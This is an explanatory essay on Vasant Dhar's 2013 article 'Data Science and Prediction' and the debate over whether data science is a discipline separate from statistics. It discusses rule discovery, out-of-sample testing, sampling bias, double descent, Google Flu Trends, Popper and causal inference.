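# Vasant Dhar's "Data Science and Prediction" and the case for a new discipline

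## What did Dhar's essay argue, and does data science need to be its own discipline?

*Data Science and Prediction* (Dhar, 2013) defines data science as the study of how to extract knowledge from data in a way that also holds for new cases. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University's Stern School of Business, published the essay in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Statisticians had already worked on data for centuries, so he opens by asking why the work needs a second name. He answers by pointing to prediction, arguing that a finding becomes a basis for decisions when it holds for cases outside the data that produced it.

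Dhar came to the subject from trading as well as from research. He took a doctorate in artificial intelligence at the University of Pittsburgh in 1984, and he worked at the investment bank Morgan Stanley from August 1994 to January 1997, according to his curriculum vitae (Dhar, 2015). He set up a data-mining group there to work on automated trading. In 1998 he founded SCT Capital Management, a hedge fund based on machine learning, according to his NYU Stern faculty profile, *Vasant Dhar*. A trader loses money on a pattern that fits last year's prices but fails on next year's, so Dhar had a reason to care about new cases, one that a scholar explaining past events may not have.

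Dhar was writing at the height of the excitement over "big data". In 2011 the consultancy McKinsey estimated that the world's data was growing by about 50% a year. Storage had become so cheap that firms kept most of what they collected in case it proved useful later. In October 2012 Thomas Davenport and DJ Patil called data scientist the sexiest job of the century in the *Harvard Business Review*. An early draft of the essay, *Data Science and Prediction* (Dhar, 2012), cites a McKinsey projection of roughly 200,000 extra "deep analytical" jobs within five years, and 1.5 to 2 million posts for managers who work with data.

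That draft is dated 29 March 2012. Dhar issued it as a working paper on 29 May through the Center for Digital Economy Research, which he then directed. By July, KDnuggets, a news site for data miners, was directing readers to it. In September he became co-director of Stern's Center for Business Analytics, which published a second working paper by him in its series on 16 October. The essay appeared in print fourteen months later. Dhar had toned down parts of it by then. The draft ends with the claim that HAL, the talking computer in the film *2001*, was about to become real, while the printed conclusion ends with advice on how organizations should adapt.

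### Learning from examples

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of a programmer having to write it. For example, in a 1970s project, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to determine from a chemical compound's mass spectrum alone whether it contained chlorine. A mass spectrum records the weights of the fragments into which a compound breaks. Trained chemists could read these spectra, but the agency sampled thousands of compounds a year and could not find or pay enough chemists.

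In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) describes how he predicted whether a compound contained chlorine from its spectrum, while working as a consultant before he joined the statistics department at Berkeley. He had the spectra of 30,000 compounds whose structure chemists already knew, and he wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that applied to any spectrum. Each answer is a feature, meaning a quantity computed from the raw data and given to the learning method. Breiman used a decision tree, which learns from the examples which questions to ask and in what order. He trained the tree on 25,000 compounds chosen at random and tested it on the other 5,000. It was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

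Those 5,000 compounds made up an out-of-sample test. Without one, the 95% would mean little, because a flexible method can reproduce the examples it learned from, including their accidental patterns. An out-of-time test holds back data from a later period and is usually harder, since the world may have changed in the meantime. Breiman ran one on ozone levels in Los Angeles. He had more than 450 weather variables, and he used five years of data for training and the last two years for the test. The project failed because the final model raised too many false alarms. Dhar uses "predictive power" to mean how well a model does on tests of this kind.

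### Why Dhar thought statistics was not enough

Dhar gives four reasons for making data science its own discipline, and the sheer quantity of data is not one of them. He concedes this near the start of the essay, which matters because much of the later case against data science attacks the idea that big data created it.

More and more data consists of text, images and video, often from networks whose members are related in complex ways. Analysts need tools from computer science, linguistics, sociology and econometrics to make sense of this data alongside ordinary tables.

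Dhar also argues that most data now passes from one computer to another. Early markup languages such as HTML laid out pages for human readers, but later ones label content so that programs can interpret it. Often the computers also make the decisions. Dhar's examples include trading systems that choose investments in fractions of a second, online advertising auctions, air traffic control and parcel routing.

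The task also differs. A conventional database gives fast answers to someone who knows what to ask, such as a bank clerk who wants every customer with two late payments. Dhar has in mind someone who does not know what to ask. He contrasts querying, which finds the data that satisfies a given pattern, with discovery, which tries to answer "What patterns satisfy this data?" A pattern is interesting if it is unexpected and actionable, and robust if one can expect it to recur in future data. Dhar illustrates the idea with the records of diabetes patients.

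The last difference is that a finding must pass a test of prediction. A finding is "actionable" in Dhar's sense only if past data allow a reliable estimate of the range of outcomes an action would bring and how likely each is. His commercial example is PayPal. Payment firms had treated all transactions as equally risky, but PayPal predicted the distribution of losses for each one and acted on it. Dhar attributes PayPal's dominance of payments between consumers to that ability. He draws the principle from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted theories to make bold predictions that could prove wrong.

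These reasons are not equally strong. Mixed data and machine-to-machine traffic were features of the technology of 2012, and an existing discipline could adapt to them. Discovery and prediction concern what counts as a finding. Dhar's case for a new field therefore depends on whether statisticians had neglected discovery and prediction. If they hadn't, his reasons only justify more computing courses.

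### What a data scientist should know

Dhar wants every data scientist to have at least a basic course in machine learning, with some text mining and markup languages. He also wants them to have a foundation in statistics, which he thinks two or three courses can provide. These would cover probability, hypothesis testing, the analysis of many variables together, and especially Bayesian methods, which revise a probability as evidence comes in. The computer science he asks for includes data structures, algorithms, databases, distributed systems, and scripting languages such as Python.

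In the March 2012 draft, Dhar does not list causation among the skills a data scientist needs. He adds it in the published version, where he says that knowledge of correlation and causation is central to nearly all modeling and that a data scientist should at least be able to tell the two apart.

Dhar considers problem formulation, the ability to set up a problem so that it has a workable solution, to be the skill that really sets people apart. It is the hardest of the skills to standardize, and he calls it to some extent a craft. He cites Herbert Simon, the economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, who studied problems that look different but share the same structure. The standard example is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Simon found that the time people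 took to solve the puzzle varied greatly with how he stated it. Dhar concludes that a problem that seems hard may only need a better representation.

In business data, the shared structure is often a rare outcome. Few people commit fraud, and few respond to a marketing offer. If one transaction in a hundred is fraudulent, a model that labels every transaction honest is right 99% of the time but catches no fraud. An analyst who has seen this problem in marketing will recognize it in fraud detection and judge the model by the rare cases it finds. An analyst without that experience may take the 99% accuracy as evidence that the model works.

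Dhar complained that university programs in computer science, engineering and business each taught some of these skills, but none yet taught the combination.

### A new field, or a larger statistics?

In April 2014 Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who had joined IBM's computer science department in 1970, called Dhar's essay "one of the best papers on the subject". His post used Dhar's question, why anyone needs data science after centuries of statistics, as its title, and *The Wall Street Journal* ran it on 2 May. He saw computer science as the precedent, because it too had grown out of mathematics, engineering and management and had met resistance. In 1965 an eminent physicist told him that good theoretical physics needed only pencil and paper. He thought that what was new in data science was all about "the difference between explaining and predicting".

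A reader, Ralph Winters, replied under the post that he did not see the point of the article. He said that people had used statistics for centuries to make actionable discoveries, and that inferential statistics, the branch used to draw conclusions about a population from a sample, is all about prediction.

Winters has a good answer to Wladawsky-Berger but a weaker one to Dhar, because Dhar does not confine statistics to explaining the past. He describes it as covering inference and our confidence in the inference, and he puts it first among the basic skills. A popular paraphrase of the essay overstates the contrast in the same way, with statistics dealing with quantitative data and description, while data science also takes in qualitative data and aims at prediction and action. The part about prediction and action is fair, but Dhar distinguishes structured from unstructured data, and he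 never reduces statistics to description.

Dhar needs to show that statisticians seldom made predictive tests the standard, though they were able to run them. Breiman had argued this twelve years earlier. He divided his profession into two cultures. Statisticians in the first assume a model of how nature produced the data, such as a linear equation plus random noise, then estimate its parameters and check how well it fits. Those in the second treat the mechanism as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on a test set. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and 2% in the second, but those figures were a guess. His reading of the journals is better evidence. He found that nearly every article in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* assumed a model at the outset, and few estimated predictive accuracy. He also had reason to distrust the usual checks,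 because in a simulation with seven variables, standard tests of fit did not reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely nonlinear.

Breiman, though, wanted to reform statistics from within. He pointed out that statisticians were early advocates of cross-validation, which involves repeatedly holding back part of the data for testing. Not all of his colleagues accepted his diagnosis. David Cox of Oxford answered that predictive success is not the primary basis for choosing a model. Bradley Efron of Stanford thought Breiman had overstated both the role of prediction and the profession's lack of interest in it.

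Both replies appear in *50 Years of Data Science*, a 2015 lecture that the Stanford statistician David Donoho published in 2017. Donoho rejects the usual grounds for separating data science from statistics. He argues that the size of datasets doesn't justify the separation, because statisticians have handled national censuses for two hundred years, and one of them, Herman Hollerith, invented the punched-card reader to process the American census. Dhar had already conceded that point. Donoho's objection to the "skills" argument is stronger. He uses the example of Hadoop, software for spreading a dataset over many computers. Finding the largest number in a column takes some expertise on such a system, but only six characters of code, "max(x)", on a single machine. Donoho calls these coping skills, which help people deal with the equipment but not draw conclusions from data. Such tools also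 go out of date too quickly to be a good foundation for a discipline. Dhar's 2012 draft named Hadoop as a sign of the new skills to come, but by the time of printing he had replaced it with cloud computing and nonrelational databases.

Of the five foundation courses in Berkeley's data science master's degree, Donoho found only one, on storing and retrieving data, that statistics departments plainly did not teach. He still sees a solid case for a science of learning from data, but he would build it by enlarging statistics, as John Tukey had urged in 1962. Though he criticizes the new programs, his views on prediction support Dhar's case, which depends on statistics having neglected prediction. He credits the success of machine learning to open contests in which every team learns from the same public data and a referee scores the entries on data that no team has seen. He thinks statisticians'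 training lacks this idea more than any other from machine learning.

Andrew Gelman (2013), a statistician at Columbia, drew the boundary differently in *Statistics is the least important part of data science*, written on 14 November, a few weeks before Dhar's essay reached print. He accepted that statistics is a subset of data science, and not the most important one, arguing that a technology company can manage without statistics but not without coding and databases. Donoho lists him among the "provocateurs", which is a little unfair, since much of the short post praises what statistics can do. Gelman also defines statistics broadly, including sampling, experimental design, model building, model checking and visualization. By that definition, most of what Dhar calls discovery and prediction already belongs to statistics, and the rest is computing.

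Dhar soon softened his position. In September 2014, he and Ritu Agarwal of the University of Maryland asked whether the new fields were really new. Agarwal and Dhar (2014), in *Big Data, Data Science, and Analytics*, grant that parts of data science are as old as statistics. They see novelty in organizations collecting data for hypotheses nobody has yet thought of, and in computers' ability to generate questions as well as answer them. They urge their own field, information systems, to take the lead because its members have spent five decades studying how computing, data and business meet. If an established discipline was so well placed to do the work, the need for a new one looks less pressing.

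A modest version of Dhar's claim still holds. Statisticians had methods for testing predictions but mostly did not insist on them, and no department taught all the skills he lists. That is a good argument for a new curriculum, but it doesn't rule out expanding statistics to cover the same material, as Breiman and Donoho wanted.

The essay has found a steady readership. Academic Influence's *Vasant Dhar* listed 702 citations for it in May 2026, the most for any of his works shown there. Exaly's *Vasant Dhar* (2024) listed 569 in February 2024. The sites may count citations differently, so the gap is only a rough guide to growth.

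Universities created data science programs while the argument continued. NYU opened a master's degree in data science in 2014. A year later the University of Michigan announced a $100 million initiative and plans to hire 35 faculty, and Donoho listed master's programs at Berkeley, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, among others. In 2021 a task force of the Association for Computing Machinery published the competencies it expected of undergraduate programs. NYU has since added a doctoral program, which Dhar has directed, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Vasant Dhar is featured as one of 12 top AI professionals*. Data science is thus a separate field in the names of degrees and professorships, but not always in how departments are organized. In November 2026, for example, NYU Stern gave Dhar the title Professor of Data Science, alongside a chair in business, and listed him in its Technology,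 Operations, and Statistics Department.

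## How can a machine find a question that nobody asked?

Dhar's case for a new discipline depends partly on discovery. To query a database for diabetes patients over 60 who take insulin, an analyst must first think of age and insulin. In discovery, she supplies the records and an outcome she cares about, and a program searches for conditions associated with that outcome. Each condition it finds defines a query that nobody had run.

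### From medication records to a rule

Dhar illustrates this in *Data Science and Prediction* with made-up health-care timelines for ten people with type 2 diabetes. Each timeline has a colored bar for every medication the person took before the diagnosis, followed by the costs of treatment and any complications after it. Five of the ten developed complications. Someone looking at the chart might wonder whether complications go with the yellow drugs, the gray ones, or yellow without blue. If a rule can require, forbid or ignore each of ten drugs, there are 3<sup>10</sup>, or about 59,000, possible rules, even without considering dates or age.

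Dhar makes the problem smaller by choosing one feature, the number of each patient's medications, as a rough measure of health before diagnosis. The count loses information, since a mild drug adds as much to it as a strong one. In the 2012 draft of *Data Science and Prediction*, he mentioned another option: recording the specific drugs and marking some as "severe". He calls this kind of choice an important creative step, and in his example a person makes it.

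Each patient is now a row with an age, a medication count, and a yes or no for complications. From these rows a learning algorithm derives a rule, printed in a figure in *Data Science and Prediction*: patients aged 37 or over who took six or more medications had complications. All five patients who fit the rule had them. Two others took six and eight medications but were only 33 and 35, and they stayed well. The remaining three were 48 or older but took four medications or fewer, and they stayed well too. (A formula in the body of the essay has "more than six" medications, which would miss two of the five cases. It is probably a slip.)

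The cutoffs are less exact than they look. Nobody in the table was 36 or took five medications, so a rule with cutoffs of 36 years and five medications would fit the ten patients equally well.

Dhar supposes that 5% of all patients in the database develop complications. A group in which everyone has them is interesting because its rate is twenty times the average. The analyst can now query the full database to find how common complications are among diabetes patients over 36 who take six or more medications. If the rate stays high, doctors can keep a closer watch on patients who fit the profile and are still well, whether or not the medications cause the complications.

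### Why the rule needs new cases

Dhar describes the search as "generate and test". The program proposes a rule, scores it against the records, keeps or changes it, and tries again. He sees this as a way to apply Popper's demand for risky predictions automatically, on a scale that was impossible before.

The more rules a program tries, the more likely it is that one will fit by luck. There are 252 ways to choose five people out of ten. If complications had nothing to do with age or medication, a rule fixed in advance that picked out five patients would have a 1 in 252 chance of picking exactly the five who had complications. A program that tried 252 such rules would find, on average, one perfect match. Dhar concedes that machine learning methods pick up noise along with real structure, often with no way to tell them apart.

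A larger invented example shows how much a fresh test helps. Suppose a program tries 1,000 worthless rules and five real ones. In each test, a worthless rule has a 1% chance of passing by luck, and a real one has an 80% chance of passing. On average, ten worthless rules and four real ones pass the first test. If the analyst then tests those fourteen on new patients, about three real rules pass, and about nine times in ten no worthless rule does.

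This only works if the new patients were not used to find the rules. An analyst who sees the results, adjusts her rules and tests them on the same patients again has made those patients part of the search. New records can also share the faults of the old ones. If a hospital records medications more thoroughly for patients who later develop complications, the medication count will look predictive in both sets of records.

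The program in Dhar's example also had a good deal of help from people, who collected the records, decided to count medications, and picked complications as the outcome to predict. The program combined age with medication count and set the cutoffs, which identified a group nobody had asked about, patients over 36 on six medications. In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar (2024) called hand-made features a bottleneck for machine learning, because someone had to turn an MRI scan into terms like "inflammation" before a program could use it. Deep learning removed much of that work. It passes raw images, text or sound through a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple connected units, and the network learns its own features. People still choose the data and, in studies like the diabetes example, the outcome to predict.

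### Does more data remove error?

Dhar also thinks large datasets make this kind of search more reliable. Following a standard textbook by Trevor Hastie and colleagues, he divides prediction error into three parts. A model may have the wrong form, as when an analyst fits a straight line to a curved relationship. Its estimates may be off because the sample is small. Some outcomes are also random, so even a perfect model will miss them. According to Dhar, big data significantly reduces the first kind of error and eliminates the second, because a huge sample is a reasonable stand-in for the population.

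He is mostly right about the first. With ten patients, an analyst can't distinguish a curve from a line, but with a million she can estimate the shape from the data. More patients don't make up for missing variables, though. If nobody recorded how severe each patient's illness was, she can't learn it by adding more patients.

The claim about sampling is weaker, because it depends on how people got into the dataset. The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the gap between a sample average and the population average:

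error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ measures how much people differ on the quantity of interest. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between a person's value and whether that person is in the sample. For example, if Trump voters are a little less willing than others to state their preference, ρ for Trump support is slightly negative. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, and the larger the population, the closer it gets.

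Meng used a large survey of voters to estimate ρ at about −0.005 for the 2016 presidential election, a negligible correlation by most standards. He then calculated its effect on an estimate based on self-reports from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. The square root is about 10 and σ is 0.5 for an evenly split electorate, so the estimate would be off by about 2.5 percentage points. The usual standard error, which assumes random sampling, would be only 0.03 points. A random sample of about 400 people would be as accurate as the 2.3 million self-reports.

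The population's size does not appear in the formula, so a bigger country with the same ρ and f has the same 2.5-point error. But the sample is larger, so the analyst states a smaller margin of error. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". The analyst also cannot estimate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it responded.

But a sample of 99% of the population has almost no error even if the selection is somewhat biased, as *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out. By Meng's formula, a sample with 99% coverage and the same ρ would be as accurate as a random sample of nearly 4 million people. At 50% coverage, a sample of more than 100 million people would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 40,000.

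Meng's result concerns averages, and he leaves predictions about individuals to later work. It still matters for the diabetes rule, because the 5% base rate and the complication rate among patients who fit the rule are both averages. A database of people who often see doctors would probably overstate both rates. Holding back some of its patients to test the rule would not expose the problem, because the healthier people missing from the database would be missing from the test too. This may not matter to a hospital that only wants predictions for patients like its own, but it should matter to anyone who wants to apply the rule elsewhere, and for that purpose "eliminates" is too strong.

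### Are simpler models more accurate?

Dhar's other technical claim is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest adequate explanation. All else being equal, he says, simpler models are more likely to predict future cases accurately. In the diabetes example, a simpler rule would ignore age and predict complications for anyone on six or more medications. It gets two of the ten patients wrong, but it has one fewer cutoff that might fit those patients only by chance. It could therefore still do better on new patients, and Dhar would choose between the rules by testing them.

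Textbooks gave a general reason to expect the simpler model to predict better. As a model becomes more flexible, its error on new cases first falls, because it can capture more real structure, and then rises, because it starts fitting noise. On this view, a model that fits its training data perfectly is too flexible.

In *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* (2019), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues looked at what happens beyond that point. In one experiment they trained a simple two-layer network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and kept increasing its number of features. The error on new images first fell and then rose, as the classical trade-off predicts. It peaked at 10,000 features, where the model was just flexible enough to fit every training image but useless for classifying new ones. With still more features, the error fell again,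 to below its earlier minimum. They called this pattern "double descent" and also found it in other neural networks and in random forests, which average many decision trees.

At the peak, essentially only one setting of the model fits all the training data, and it needs extreme values to do so. With more features, many settings fit perfectly, and training produces the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to give a smoother function. Belkin and colleagues therefore describe their result as a form of Occam's razor. They also note that very large datasets may have too many examples for a network to fit perfectly, and in that case the textbook curve is still the better guide.

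By 2024 Dhar had seen language models improve steadily as developers added parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. He wrote in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* that "massive parameterization might be necessary for complex generalization". If simplicity is measured by the number of parameters, that is hard to reconcile with his preference in 2013 for "sparser models".

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that it is a poor measure. He wants models that can represent almost anything but are biased toward simple solutions when those fit. His example is a polynomial, a curve built from powers of x. A modeler could rule out high powers, or allow them with a penalty that grows with the power. If the data lie on a line, the penalized model fits a line, and if they don't, it can fit a curve. Wilson compared a penalized polynomial of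 degree 15 with an unpenalized one and with a simple quadratic, on three problems with varying amounts of data. The penalized version did at least as well as the others every time.

He backs this up with a mathematical guarantee that is decades old. With probability at least 1 − δ, a model's expected error on new cases is no more than

training error + √((log(1/P) + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples and P is a weight assigned to the model before seeing the data. (This form is for error rates, which run from 0 to 1.) If shorter descriptions get larger weights, the guarantee depends on how far the trained model can be compressed. Take an invented case, a model that compresses to 5,000 bits. At 95% confidence, its error on new cases exceeds its training error by at most about 19 percentage points after 50,000 examples, and by at most about 6 after 500,000. The number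 of parameters doesn't enter the calculation. Wilson cites work showing that larger networks often compress to a smaller size after training than smaller ones do.

He calls the reason they do so "a fascinating open question". Networks also tend to favor simple functions before any training, purely because of how they are built and initialized. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization* (2026) examines whether any of that preference is still visible after training. Dhar's advice still holds if "simple" means having a short description, but double descent is a clear counterexample if it means having few variables or parameters.

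### How machine-found hypotheses have fared

Researchers still have to turn a machine's prediction into a hypothesis. In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a network that predicted patients' knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians could. The X-rays must contain signs of damage that doctors don't recognize, but the researchers could not identify them.

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, tried to turn a prediction into a statement that people can understand and test. They studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime. The data covered 51,751 arrests between 2017 and 2020 and included charges, criminal records and mug shots. Judges jailed about 23% of the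 defendants.

The economists trained a neural network to predict the judge's decision from the mug shot alone. They measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen jailed defendant above a randomly chosen released one, where guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.625, and a model that also used the charge and criminal record scored 0.780. By that measure the face accounts for 45% of the predictable part of the decision, and by another measure for 27%. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants the network ranked highest 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter it ranked lowest. The gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points. The economists did not claim that a face reveals criminality.

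Age, sex, race, skin tone, facial traits known from psychology and people's guesses about whom the judge would jail together explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. To find out what else the network used, the researchers generated pairs of artificial mug shots that were as alike as possible except in their predicted chance of detention. They asked paid participants to guess which face in each pair scored higher. Accuracy began slightly above chance and rose to nearly 70% with feedback. Many participants then said the faces differed in how well-groomed the person looked. When the researchers repeated the exercise with grooming held constant, participants named a fuller or heavier face.

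In the real cases, defendants with either trait were released more often. The detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the most well-groomed quarter of defendants than for the least well-groomed, and 7 points lower for the most heavy-faced quarter than for the least. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known of either pattern.

To guard against the danger of repeated testing, Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside 19,009 cases until the journal had accepted their article. These included 4,759 cases from the last six months of the period, which let them also test their findings on later cases. The main findings held up. It is less certain whether grooming itself changes judges' decisions, because the separate experiment on this used volunteers playing the judge. The volunteers were more likely to jail people whose photographs the researchers had altered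 to look less well-groomed or less heavy-faced.

Ludwig and Mullainathan's study is good evidence for Dhar's claim that a machine can find questions people might not consider. It also shows how much people contribute. The researchers chose to study judges and thought of using mug shots, and volunteers put the patterns into words. The researchers accept that their method can't produce a concept people don't already have.

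## Is accurate prediction enough for knowledge or for action?

Dhar's demand that a finding predict new cases comes from Popper's *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). Popper admired Einstein's theory of relativity because it made predictions that could easily have failed. He thought less of Alfred Adler's psychology, which could explain any behavior. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who dies trying to save the child. Adler could explain both acts by feelings of inferiority, with the first man needing to prove that he dared to commit the crime and the second that he dared to attempt the rescue. A theory that fits both men doesn't help predict what either will do.

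In *Data Science and Prediction*, Dhar uses this standard to compare physics with social science. Physicists explain and predict with the same model. The equations for the forces on a space shuttle explain its path, and an engineer can use them to predict what would happen if she changed the thrust. A model that is right 95% of the time is not good enough for that purpose. Social scientists would be pleased with 95%, because their models are simplified approximations of how people behave. Dhar complains that they still concentrate on showing that A causes B, without seriously considering how well the theory predicts. Economists, for example, often make opposite forecasts from the same facts.

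Poor prediction shows that a causal theory is incomplete, as Dhar says, but it doesn't show that the theory is false. Suppose a training program raises each participant's annual pay by $1,000, and other factors make pay vary with a standard deviation of $20,000. If half the population takes the program, knowing who took it accounts for about 0.06% of the variation in pay. That is almost useless for forecasting what any one person will earn, but a government deciding whether to fund the program needs to know about the $1,000.

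### Patterns before reasons

Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, went much further than Dhar in a June 2008 article called "The End of Theory". He quoted the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful, and argued, using Google as his main example, that scientists with enough data no longer needed models. He said they could run statistical algorithms over the data without any hypothesis, because "Correlation is enough."

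*The End of Theory* (2008), a blog post that reused his headline, replied that the algorithms contain their own assumptions. Without constraints in the underlying statistical models, the patterns would be "mere coincidences". The physicist Sean Carroll raised a different objection in *What Good is a Theory?* (2008). Kepler had found rules for how the planets move, but the theory that followed applied much more widely and let physicists claim to understand what was going on. Carroll considers understanding, in some sense, the primary goal of science.

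Dhar rejects Anderson's claim that the traditional scientific method is dead, but he thinks prediction can come before theory. His example is a health researcher who noticed that coronary failure often came some months after a serious infection. The researcher guessed that the infection had inflamed the arteries and loosened plaque, though other explanations were possible. Dhar suggests that if the pattern predicts well, it may deserve publication before anyone has settled on the cause. He quotes a line from a 2001 paper on financial prediction that he wrote with D. Chou: "patterns emerge before reasons for them become apparent". His only evidence for it is that it seems true to professionals in finance, marketing and health care, which does not show how often the reasons are found later.

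### Updating a model instead of explaining it

Dhar comes closer to Anderson when he discusses concept drift, a change over time in the relationship a model has learned. For example, a bank's fraud model loses accuracy as thieves change their methods. If the relationship keeps shifting and every model is an approximation anyway, Dhar asks, why not fit the best predictive model to the data so far and update it periodically? He sees little point in a detailed causal model that predicts poorly and will probably get worse. He would build a causal model where people can be reasonably confident that it is complete and stable.

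Google Flu Trends is a good test of this advice. The service used Google searches to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. To build it, Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). With so many candidates, some were bound to match by coincidence, and the engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which rise and fall with the flu season. The first version missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which came outside the usual season, so Google revised it that year. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the revised version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. In early 2013, its estimate was more than double the CDC's.

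The most likely cause is changes to Google's own search engine. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever". Changes like these could increase flu-related searches even if flu cases had not risen.

A simple projection from the CDC's older reports had an average error about a third smaller than Google's. A model that combined both sources and corrected for Google's recent mistakes had less than half of Google's error. This supports Dhar, since regular updating would have removed most of the error. Updating worked because the CDC published the true figures with a delay of only about two weeks. With a model that predicts deaths over the next year, each correction takes a year, and users may act on many bad predictions in the meantime. Some idea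 of why searches track flu would also have helped Google, because it would have given a reason to check the model after a change to the search engine.

### Does Popper support Dhar?

Popper criticized induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. He held that passing tests gives a theory a good record but never makes it more probable. He thought it reasonable to act on the best-tested theory available, but he denied that its record gave any assurance of future success. Dhar needs that assurance to call a finding actionable.

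Dhar openly relies on induction. The 2012 draft of *Data Science and Prediction* describes machine learning as "statistical induction" and presents big data as a way to reduce some of induction's errors. In the printed essay, Dhar grants that induction has limits but says the volume of data makes it productive. (The draft also describes Popper as favoring theories that "are not falsifiable", the opposite of his view. Dhar corrected this in print.) Popper therefore supports the part of Dhar's method that throws out models that fail, but not trusting the ones that pass.

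The usual test on held-back data is also less demanding than the tests Popper admired. Einstein predicted effects that nobody had yet measured. A diabetes model tested on more patients from the same hospital only has to predict well for patients like those it learned from. Testing it on patients from a later year or another country would be closer to Popper's idea.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of rules is a measure from learning theory that resembles falsifiability. It is the largest number of cases, chosen to suit the family, that its rules can fit whatever the outcomes are. Take the rules of the form "patients on c or more medications have complications". Some rule of this form fits any single patient, sick or well. But if one patient takes three medications and another takes seven, no rule of this form predicts complications for the first and not the second. The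 VC dimension is therefore 1. A family that could fit every possible outcome for any number of patients would rule out nothing, like Adler's psychology. When the VC dimension is small compared with the number of examples, a rule's error on those examples is probably close to its error on new ones.

That guarantee rests on the inductive assumption that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Spelda and Stritecky argue that an account of how machine learning limits inductive risk is incomplete without generalizations about the uniformity between models and their targets. Google Flu Trends failed when that uniformity no longer held.

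Philosophers who accept induction can view Dhar's position more favorably. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of AlphaFold 2, a deep learning model that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Its predictions now cover over 200 million proteins, and a large share of them appear to be very accurate when checked against data. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that this record justifies believing that the next prediction will be true, or at least an excellent approximation. Someone can be justified in believing this without being able to explain how the network reached its answer.

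Beisbart treats understanding as a separate question from knowledge and is much more hesitant about it, saying that "perhaps" AlphaFold 2 can provide an understanding of protein folding. This distinction fits Dhar's essay. A good record on similar cases can justify a belief about the next case, which is all that Dhar's definition of data science requires. But that record doesn't provide the understanding that Carroll wanted, which Dhar's health researcher still had to look for after finding the pattern.

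### Which decisions need causes?

Dhar concedes that prediction alone can't establish what an intervention would do. In his diabetes example, people on many medications had more complications, but they may have been sicker to begin with. To take an invented example, suppose 100 patients are severely ill and 100 are mildly ill. Severely ill patients have a 50% chance of complications and mildly ill ones 10%, regardless of medication. Doctors give six or more medications to 80 of the severely ill patients and 20 of the mildly ill ones. On average, 42 of the 100 patients on six or more medications would have complications, compared with 18 of the other 100.

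| | Six or more medications | Fewer than six |
|---|---|---|
| Severe patients | 80 | 20 |
| Mild patients | 20 | 80 |
| Expected complications | 42 | 18 |

The medication count is a good predictor because the complication rate is 42% among patients on six or more medications and 18% among the others. But if doctors limited every patient to five medications, the overall rate would stay at 30%. In the notation of Judea Pearl, whose work on causation Dhar cites, P(complications | six or more) is 42%, while P(complications | do(six or more)) is 30%. The "do" means that someone sets the number of medications regardless of the patient's condition.

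Collecting more records of the same kind would not change these figures. Dhar calls such data "passive" because they record what happened and not what would have happened under another treatment. He is blunter in the final section of the 2012 draft of *Data Science and Prediction*, which he opens with "There is no free lunch" and where he warns that "we cannot know the consequences of things that did not transpire". He adds that several patterns that look different may have the same underlying cause, and that we would have no way to tell. He cut this passage from the printed essay but kept the point about passive data.

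Dhar mentions two ways to identify causes. Sometimes the data contain a natural experiment, as when some doctors use a new drug and others an old one on comparable patients. Internet companies can also run randomized experiments cheaply. In 2012 Sinan Aral and Dylan Walker used one to test whether people adopt a video game because their friends influence them or because friends have similar tastes. But Dhar cites estimates that clinical trials exclude as much as 80% of the situations in which a doctor might prescribe a drug, such as when a patient is already taking several others. Doctors may have only observational data for those patients.

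Other decisions need no causal knowledge of this kind. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a policymaker in a drought, who is considering a rain dance, with one who sees clouds and is considering an umbrella. The first has to know whether dancing causes rain. The second only needs the chance of rain. Let X be the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of the decision on the payoff is then

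dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The first term is the direct value of the decision. For an umbrella, this depends on how much rain falls (Y), so the policymaker needs to predict Y. The second term covers any change in the outcome that the decision causes, so she needs causal knowledge to estimate it. The second term is zero for an umbrella, which has no effect on rain, and the first is zero for a rain dance, which has no direct value.

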